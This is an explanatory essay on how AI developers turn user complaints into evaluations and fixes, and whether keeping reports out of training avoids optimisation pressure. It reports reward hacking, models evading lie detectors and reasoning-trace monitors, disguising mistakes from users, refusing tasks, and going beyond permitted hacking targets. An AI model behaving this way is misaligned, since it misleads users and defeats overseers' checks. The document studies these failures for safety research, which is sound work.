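A first definition might require that the user says a claim is out of date, the user is right, and the assistant repeats the claim without checking it or admitting doubt. Reviewers will soon find cases that this doesn't settle, such as an assistant that apologises and then gives the same answer. Two reviewers should label the same 100 conversations separately, discuss their disagreements and reword the definition. They should then label 100 new conversations, because they have already discussed the answers to the first 100.

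Even specialists still find some definitions hard to apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or suggest that the user is emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach.

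Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI did not publish how often the clinicians called replies undesirable. If they did so half the time, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. A small difference between two models' ratings could therefore depend on which clinicians did the rating.

### Estimating how common the failure is

The developer next applies the definition to a random sample of conversations rather than to reports, using a language model as a grader. People check the conversations that the grader flags, and the developer calculates

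prevalence = share flagged × precision / sensitivity

*Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that contain the failure. If the grader flags 300 of 100,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 200 of those 300, precision is 0.667. If the grader also catches 80% of real cases, the prevalence is 0.3% × 0.667 / 0.8, or 0.25%.

Sensitivity is the weak point, because measuring it requires finding cases that the grader missed. Testing the grader on conversations that users reported would probably overestimate its sensitivity, since people tend to report the blatant cases. If the grader actually catches only 40% of cases, the prevalence is 0.5%, twice the first estimate.

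OpenAI had the same difficulty and warned that its estimates might change substantially. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. It also found explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages.

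These figures describe users' conditions, not ChatGPT's mistakes. OpenAI reported how much the rate of bad replies fell but not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 60% to 21%.

### Building an evaluation from real conversations

Replaying user reports is the most direct way to turn them into an evaluation. Anthropic did this with sycophantic conversations, and does it with shared conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models handled badly. This tests whether the model can recover from a bad start, which is harder than answering well from the beginning.

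A test made of old failures is biased in favour of new models. Suppose two models each mishandle a random 30% of a large set of prompts, independently of each other. If the developer keeps only the prompts that the old model mishandled, the old model scores zero and the new one about 70%, although neither is better. Anthropic acknowledges that in its own tests, a new model that behaved just as badly, but in different situations, would look safer. In the test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview did better than Claude Opus 4.6, but how much better depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic replayed.

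Developers can use Clio to write realistic tests without copying anyone's conversation. Anthropic used it to assess Mythos Preview's welfare, examining the model's preferences and apparent emotions. For one test, a model wrote 3,600 tasks, 3,170 of them based on Clio's clusters of real usage. Mythos Preview then chose which task it would rather do from pairs of them. For another test, Clio clustered conversations in which existing models had shown positive, neutral or negative emotion. In 97% of those with negative emotion, Claude had failed at a task and the user had criticised it. Claude Opus 4.6 then played the user in 30 simulated conversations for each cluster. Under repeated criticism, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had become increasingly distressed, but Mythos Preview generally did not.

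Neither test targeted a failure that users had reported, but the method would work for one. A developer could take a cluster of reports about disputed deadlines and write artificial conversations in which the assistant's source is a year old. The developer would still need the reports, because monitoring can miss what users notice. Several people using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic said that it had given up on tasks it considered too difficult and refused to continue. Automatic monitoring of the model's apparent emotions had not detected this, but Anthropic heard about it often enough to suspect that these were not isolated incidents.

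A third method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses a uniform random sample of conversations instead of selecting difficult ones. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It uses the resulting rates as forecasts and checks them after release by running the same graders on live traffic. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

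The researchers compared these forecasts with OpenAI's usual evaluations, built from prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The usual evaluations did so in 7 of 13, which is about chance. This is a serious weakness of tests made only from known failures, such as those a developer would build by simply collecting reported conversations.

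The forecasts were less reliable as estimates of exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found them no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. In the worst case, they predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. Predictions based on WildChat were weaker but still useful, so outsiders can run a version of the test, though they can't check the results that depend on OpenAI's private traffic.

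A random sample also contains few cases of a rare failure, so the developer needs targeted tests as well. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise whose faulty setup makes it impossible for the model to solve without going outside the permitted targets.

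### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the main remedies. The time for a rollback comes from GPT-4o, and the others are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Everyone using the new version | Removes the update's improvements too, and fails if the old version had the same fault |
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation in that product | The model may not follow it, and it can change unrelated replies |
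| Classifier | Days to weeks | Only conversations that it recognises | False alarms and interruptions |
| New training data | Days to weeks | Every product that uses the model | Can weaken other abilities |
| Broader retraining | Weeks to months | Every product that uses the model | Changes many behaviours at once, so causes are hard to identify |

A sensible first attempt at fixing the boots case is a system prompt, which could tell the assistant to check the date of its source whenever a user disputes a fact. Anthropic found that extra instructions improved how Claude behaved on programming tasks, but during Mythos Preview's training, prompts telling the model not to get around access restrictions did not always work.

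A classifier would work poorly for this failure, because detecting that the assistant is out of date requires checking the facts. It makes more sense when the conversation itself contains warning signs. Anthropic automatically detects suicidal thoughts and self-harm so that it can refer people to crisis resources. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It could do this without first retraining the default model, but users noticed the switching and some objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained that the system switched models one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

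Training can change the assistant's habits more generally, but the obvious training examples for the boots case all show an assistant accepting a correction. A model trained only on these might go from stubborn to sycophantic, accepting false corrections too. The training data and the evaluation should therefore include matching conversations in which the user is wrong.

### Testing on conversations the developer has not used

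Before designing a fix, the developer should set aside some of the reported conversations for testing, dividing them by user and topic so that near-copies of the training examples don't end up in the test. If the developer trains on conversations about shops and visas and the assistant also improves on medicines and earthquakes, the fix has probably changed the general behaviour. After release, the developer can check a random sample of traffic to see whether the improvement reached real users.

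OpenAI made its update of 3 October 2025 through further training and changes to the product. It reported tests using live traffic, automatic grading and review by clinicians. The first two kinds of test compared the new model with GPT-5 as of 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Fall in bad replies, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies, automatic grading |
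|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

All three methods show that the model improved, and the clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive because they don't depend on an automatic grader. The size of the improvement is much less certain. In the automatic test on psychosis and mania, bad replies fell from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new model, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o, found a reduction of only 39%. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August model did, or the automatic grader may have scored the new model too highly. Clinicians' ratings of the August model would help to tell these explanations apart, but OpenAI gave none.

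Two features of the automatic tests also favoured the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. OpenAI also used its guides both to teach the model and to measure it, so a high score shows that the model follows the guides, not necessarily that users are better off. All of the results are OpenAI's own, and it published no outside check of them.

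The addendum also reports that most other safety scores rose, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and false ones rose from 49% to 52%. Chance alone would not usually produce a 3-point rise with that many questions, but the results don't show whether the work on sensitive conversations caused it. In a later project on recognising risks that build up over time, OpenAI, again using its own internal testing, found no meaningful user preference between everyday chats with and without the new feature.

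### Having AI agents find the fix

Developers may soon automate much of the work between evaluating a model and fixing its failures. An early system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards). In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tried a similar approach on ten failures, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy and privacy violations.

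For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect benchmark result that it closed, so raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to test a fix in several ways.

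The paper does not say that any of the ten failures came from user reports. The researchers chose failures that were widely studied, plausible in a deployed model and measurable with public benchmarks. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A category of failure found through reports starts out without one, so people would first have to define the category and build the evaluation.

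The side effects deserve more attention than the headline result. The models became worse at following instructions after all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These fixes passed the researchers' check because it tested only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop might be due to chance, but it is hard to dismiss all ten that way. The check also covered only instruction following, mathematics and general knowledge. The sycophancy fix trained a model not to give in to users' mistaken beliefs, but the check could not have shown whether the model had also become worse at accepting valid corrections, which was the fault in the conversation about the boots.

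In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and outsiders have not checked these results either. The researchers have released their code, so others can repeat the experiments on open models, but they cannot repeat the one on Opus.

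### Why fewer complaints may not mean fewer failures

After a fix, the most convenient number to watch is the complaint rate, but it depends on more than the model:

complaints = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

If the assistant stands by outdated information 2,500 times per million conversations, and users notice 40% of these cases and report 5% of those, the developer receives 50 complaints per million conversations. A fix that halved the failures would reduce this to 25, but so would several changes that fix nothing.

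Complaints may fall because users leave. If questions about current rules make up 10% of conversations and half of the people who ask them switch to another assistant, complaints fall to about 26 per million, even though the assistant fails just as often on these questions. A random sample of all conversations would also show fewer failures. To tell whether the assistant has improved, the developer has to measure the failure rate among questions about current rules or use a fixed set of test prompts.

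Users may also stay but stop reporting, perhaps because earlier complaints changed nothing. If they report 2.5% of the failures they notice instead of 5%, complaints fall to 25. Grading a random sample gives the right answer here, because a grader can find failures that users don't report.

The most worrying possibility is that the fix itself makes the failure harder to notice. An assistant trained to sound less stubborn might thank the user for the correction, say that policies vary, and tell her she probably has thirty days. If only 20% of users noticed the mistake instead of 40%, complaints would halve even if the assistant made it just as often. A grader that looks for stubbornness may also miss the mistake, so someone has to check the answer against the shop's current page. Sheahan's AI judges found some failures in ChatGPT conversations that users did not seem to have noticed, and a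 developer that keeps fixing whatever people notice may be left with more and more of these.

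## Whether discovery-only use avoids optimisation pressure

The main argument for discovery-only use is that a developer can learn from complaints without teaching the model to avoid complaints. The argument holds only if training a model to pass a test really differs from withholding the test until training is over. Otherwise, reading complaints and fixing the problems they reveal would just be a slower way of training on them.

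### Training against a test and testing afterwards

In the Alignment Forum post on misalignment detectors, Matt MacDermott argues that the difference is real. He imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended, of which only 10% work. The developer also has a test for misalignment that is right 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike. But any misaligned model that fails the test could pass after a slight change that leaves it misaligned.

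Suppose the developer trains 100 models, one from each idea, and tests them only when they are finished. Nine of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer throws away every model that fails, half of those left are aligned.

Suppose the developer lowers the reward whenever a model fails the test during training. Training can make the slight change in each misaligned model, which is much easier than making it aligned. Nearly all 100 models pass, but only 10 are aligned. The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but this 10% is a plausible guess, because nobody can be sure how training would change a model.

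Complaints are also easy to reduce without fixing the failures behind them. An assistant that gives outdated answers can attract fewer complaints by becoming accurate or by wording its mistakes so that users don't notice them, and the second may well be the smaller change.

Testing afterwards means training between five and six models for each one the developer keeps, since only 18 of the 100 pass. The benefit depends on the quality of the ideas and the test. If 1% of the ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. MacDermott acknowledges that developers rarely pick ideas at random. They try ideas similar to those that scored well, and they usually want the highest score rather than a bare pass. Both habits bring back some of the pressure, though he thinks far less than training does.

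### When training on the test is better

A reply on the same forum disputes the general rule. It puts the argument in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 10 to 90, or 1/9, before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one (0.9 / 0.1). Multiplying 1/9 by 9 gives odds of 1, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

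Training on the test weakens it, since more misaligned models will pass, but it may also produce more aligned models to begin with. Suppose the test becomes useless because every model passes, but the share of aligned models rises from 10% to 60%. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model, which is better than 50%, and has to train only one. If aligned models are still three times as likely as misaligned ones to pass, any share above 25% gives a better than 50% chance that a model that passes is aligned. According to the reply, the share could rise because a model early in training may not be capable of faking good behaviour, so rewarding good behaviour at that stage could make it a lasting habit.

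The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is over how much training on a particular signal improves the model and how much it spoils the signal. Ratings seem a poor signal to train on where users enjoy the failure, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Training may well be the better choice for factual errors, but the developer doesn't need to use complaints as the reward. After a complaint about the boots, a reviewer can check the shop's current page, and the developer can then reward the assistant for giving the returns period stated there, whether or not anyone complains.

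Another objection on the forum is that training ideas are likely to fail together, because they often come from the same people and rest on the same assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes the test, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer that kept training models until one passed, and ignored the failures, would believe the chance was 50% no matter how many had failed.

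The same caution applies to fixes. If complaints about outdated answers stop only after the fifth fix, the developer should trust that fix less than it would have trusted a first fix that stopped them.

### Fixing failures and hiding them

Even a developer that never trains on reports will change the mix of failures that remain. Suppose an assistant has 100 equally common kinds of failure, and users only ever report 50 of them. The developer reads the reports and properly fixes 40 of those kinds. That leaves 10 reported and 50 unreported kinds, so the unreported share has risen from 50% to 83%. But there are still only 50 unreported kinds, and the assistant fails in 40 fewer ways.

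Suppose the developer uses the reports as a reward instead. Training removes 15 of the reported kinds of failure and changes another 25 so that users no longer notice them.

| | Reported kinds | Unreported kinds | Total | Unreported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Developer fixes 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| Training fixes 15 and hides 25 | 10 | 75 | 85 | 88% |

Complaints fall by the same amount whether the developer only fixes failures or training hides them, and the share of failures that go unreported is too similar to tell the two cases apart. The number of unreported failures is more useful, since it stays at 50 in the first case and rises to 75 in the second. To estimate it, the developer needs a random sample of conversations and a grader that checks the facts.

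The numbers are invented, but the model in the simulated booking experiment did replace an obvious failure with a subtler one.

The change in mix also matters, though much less than hidden failures. As the developer deals with the problems users report, complaints reveal less about how the assistant fails, and staff may wrongly take a month with few complaints as a sign that the assistant is doing well.

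Discovery-only use can hide failures too, because a fix may disguise a mistake without correcting it. If 10 of the 40 fixes do this, complaints still stop in all 40 cases, so a developer that looks only at complaints will keep every fix and end up with 60 unreported kinds of failure. Discovery-only use produces these disguises by accident, whereas reward training makes them more likely with every update, because a disguised mistake scores better than an obvious one.

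### How strongly choosing between versions selects

Choosing between finished versions can also favour one whose mistakes go unnoticed, but only if such a version is among them. Suppose 1% of the versions a developer might produce are unusually good at hiding their mistakes. If the developer makes eight versions at random and releases the one with the fewest complaints, the chance of releasing such a version is at most 7.7%, which is the chance that the eight include one.

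A more general measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probability q(y) of releasing version y when the developer chooses by complaints with the probability p(y) when it picks at random:

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

The result is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if choosing makes no difference. For the best of n versions,

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible versions from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of releasing a version with rank u by n × u^(n−1), which is n for the best version and close to zero for those near the bottom. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the released versions gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

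| Versions compared | Largest possible shift (nats) | Largest chance of releasing a version with a one-in-100 trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 8% |
| 27 | 2.33 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | Almost 100% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The paper studies the choice between a model's replies, but the same mathematics applies to the choice between versions. If only two replies are possible and they are equally likely, the shift can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many the developer samples. Choosing has less effect when the candidates are alike. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit and similar ones for other measures of the shift.

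The limit applies to one round of choosing between versions that the developer produced independently. If the developer picks the best of eight versions for each of ten releases, and builds each release on the previous one, the total shift could reach 12 nats. If staff also study which versions scored well and design the next ones to match, the formula no longer applies.

Reward training accumulates optimisation pressure in the same way, but much faster. When Meta trained on hearts, it kept the best of four replies to each prompt, which shifts the choice of reply by at most 0.64 nats. But Meta then trained the model on the replies it kept, and repeated this for about 10,000 steps. A developer choosing between versions at each release would need many years to make that many choices.

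### What happens when developers reuse a test

A developer that checks version after version on the same conversations may choose versions that suit those conversations only by luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, using examples with 10,000 random attributes each. They labelled every example by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They then picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-back test set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set, but only because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

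Researchers have disagreed about how often this happens in practice. On Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model, contestants can check their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, and Kaggle scores them on another part once, at the end. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same team, claimed that comparing the two scores often revealed significant overfitting.

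In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries, and found little sign of it. Even among the best entries, any effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions were contests where the test set was very small or the organisers had not split the data at random.

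*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports similar results in image recognition, using new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but the best models on the old tests were still the best on the new ones. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drops.

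Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect by training 36,000 models. They tried settings, such as how fast a model learns, in batches of 30 combinations, and picked the best of each batch either by its score on the final test or by its score on separate data. Choosing by the final test inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 cases they highlight, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On a common image benchmark, choosing by the final test gained nothing in 48% of runs, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. In a broader set of experiments, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from repeated checking in about 60% of searches.

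The ranking of models barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned them all on the test. But a model tuned on the test has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a new model to pass an evaluation built from reports, comparing it on that evaluation with an older model that was not adjusted this way will exaggerate the improvement.

Evaluations built from reports may also be small enough for luck to inflate the best score. Suppose eight versions of a model each handle half of all disputed facts correctly. On a test of 40 conversations, the best of the eight will score about 61% on average. On a test of 4,000, the best will score about 51%.

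These studies are good evidence that a developer can reuse a large test many times without much distortion. But they tested only whether a score would hold up on new data of the same kind. If a flattering model gets few complaints from one group of users, it will probably get few from the next group too, and this doesn't show that its answers are good. OpenAI could have repeated its A/B test of GPT-4o on new users every day and still have found that they liked the update. Testing on new data can reveal that a good score was luck, but to detect a bad proxy a developer needs a different kind of check, such as comparing answers with the facts.

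### How the pressure returns

A developer that has promised to keep reports out of the reward can still reintroduce them through its launch metrics, graders, reviewers' labels or staff targets.

Launch metrics create optimisation pressure when a developer releases whichever version gets the best reactions, and the problem grows with the number of versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only their best result. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, random error would have made the best score too high. If the error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the best score would be about 20 points too high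 on average.

Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for Cohere, which competes on the site, recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to a few versions at a time, such as three. A developer could set itself similar limits. Under discovery-only use, a jump in complaints could lead staff to stop a release, but they would not favour a version for drawing few complaints.

Using reports only as an alarm still selects slightly for versions that hide their mistakes. If the alarm stops half of all ordinary versions but none that hide their mistakes, the share that hide them will rise from 1% of all versions to about 2% of those that get through. The developer also gives up its cheapest large comparison, and it may release a version that people dislike for reasons its staff missed.

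Graders based on user complaints can reintroduce optimisation pressure even if no one decides to train on the complaints. For example, one team might write a grader to measure how often the assistant stands by outdated information, and another team might add the grader's score to the reward. If the grader doesn't count a response as a failure when the assistant admits some doubt, training may produce an assistant that hedges and then repeats the outdated information.

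The developer can reduce this risk by building two graders from different conversations, having different people write the definitions, and training on only one of the graders. But reports of a new failure are scarce. If the developer splits 40 conversations into two sets of 20, the standard error of a 50% score rises from about 8 percentage points to 11. The developer also loses the training signal from the grader it doesn't train on, which may be the better of the two.

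Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, makes a held-back test last longer. It compares a model's score on the held-back examples with its score on examples that staff can use freely. If the two are close, staff see only the score on the free examples. If they differ by more than a slightly random margin, staff see the held-back score with some noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops returning scores. In the coin-toss experiment, this method prevented the false result of 63%. As in differential privacy, the noise limits how much anyone can learn about individual examples, so staff cannot fit their choices to them. However, the scores are less precise, and staff eventually have to wait for new conversations, which could take a long time if the failure is rare.

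Reviewers' labels are tempting as training data because the developer has already paid for them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what can happen when a detector influences such labels. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, on 5% of the examples. Simulated reviewers then labelled the rest, and the detector affected training only through these labels. The reviewers chose a lie over the truth about 73% of the time if the detector had missed it, but rarely if the detector had caught it.

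The outcome depended on the training method. When the model tried out its own answers and learned from a reward, it sometimes lied in more than 85% of its answers while evading the detector. It became honest instead if the detector caught enough of the lies, or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When the model learned only from fixed pairs of answers, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

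The experiment used small models and assumed that reviewers liked lies they didn't detect. Users' approval of flattering advice suggests that this assumption is plausible. Cundy and Gleave point out that just giving labellers a tool that flags deception would create the same incentive. Their results also suggest that writing new examples of good behaviour after an investigation, which discovery-only use allows, is safer than using reviewers' labels to build a reward. A model that learns from fixed examples has fewer chances to find an answer that reviewers would wrongly approve.

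For similar reasons, some developers keep *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its answer, out of the reward. If a model is penalised for writing down a plan to cheat, it may keep cheating but stop writing the plan down. But a developer that patches every kind of cheating it finds in the traces also selects for cheating that the traces don't reveal, because only those kinds remain.

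A developer can keep reviewers' labels out of the reward by storing them apart from its training data, recording the purpose of each label, and requiring someone outside the training team to approve any other use. The developer then has to pay for new training examples and may have to train without some of its best material, such as clinicians' judgements of conversations about suicide.

A developer that refuses to train on data from users could miss a large improvement. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made of similar questions. They take this as evidence that companies can fit their models to the Arena without making them better in general. But the questions came from real people, so part of the gain may reflect a model that is more useful to them.

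Staff targets create optimisation pressure even if complaints are never used for training. Suppose a company pays a team a bonus for halving complaints about outdated answers. The team could correct the answers, but it could also make the assistant apologise more or move the report button into a menu. Even if nobody acts dishonestly, a team that tries 20 changes and keeps those that reduce complaints will keep some that only make people less likely to report problems.

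A better target would be the failure rate in a random sample graded by another team, but measuring this takes more work. If the assistant stands by outdated information in 0.25% of conversations, the developer would need to grade about 19,000 conversations before the fix and another 19,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. Managers would also lose a number they can check every morning. They could instead set a target for how quickly staff investigate reports, but this might encourage staff to close difficult cases too soon.

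### What the restriction achieves

Discovery-only use removes the strongest source of optimisation pressure, which is training that compares millions of replies and makes the ones users approve of more likely. Some pressure remains because people still choose between versions, judge fixes and try to meet targets. This pressure is usually much weaker, and a developer can limit it by comparing fewer versions, recording failed attempts and measuring results in conversations that users did not flag or report. The evidence is indirect, coming from small experiments, simple models of selection and tests with known right answers, but all of it suggests that discovery-only use makes hidden failures less likely.

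The restriction is most valuable where users often approve of bad answers, as in advice about relationships. It matters least where a developer can check the answer and reward accuracy directly. By itself, it does nothing to reveal the 50 kinds of failure that nobody reports. It also works only if the developer enforces it on its own teams, which will often have good reasons to want the data for training.
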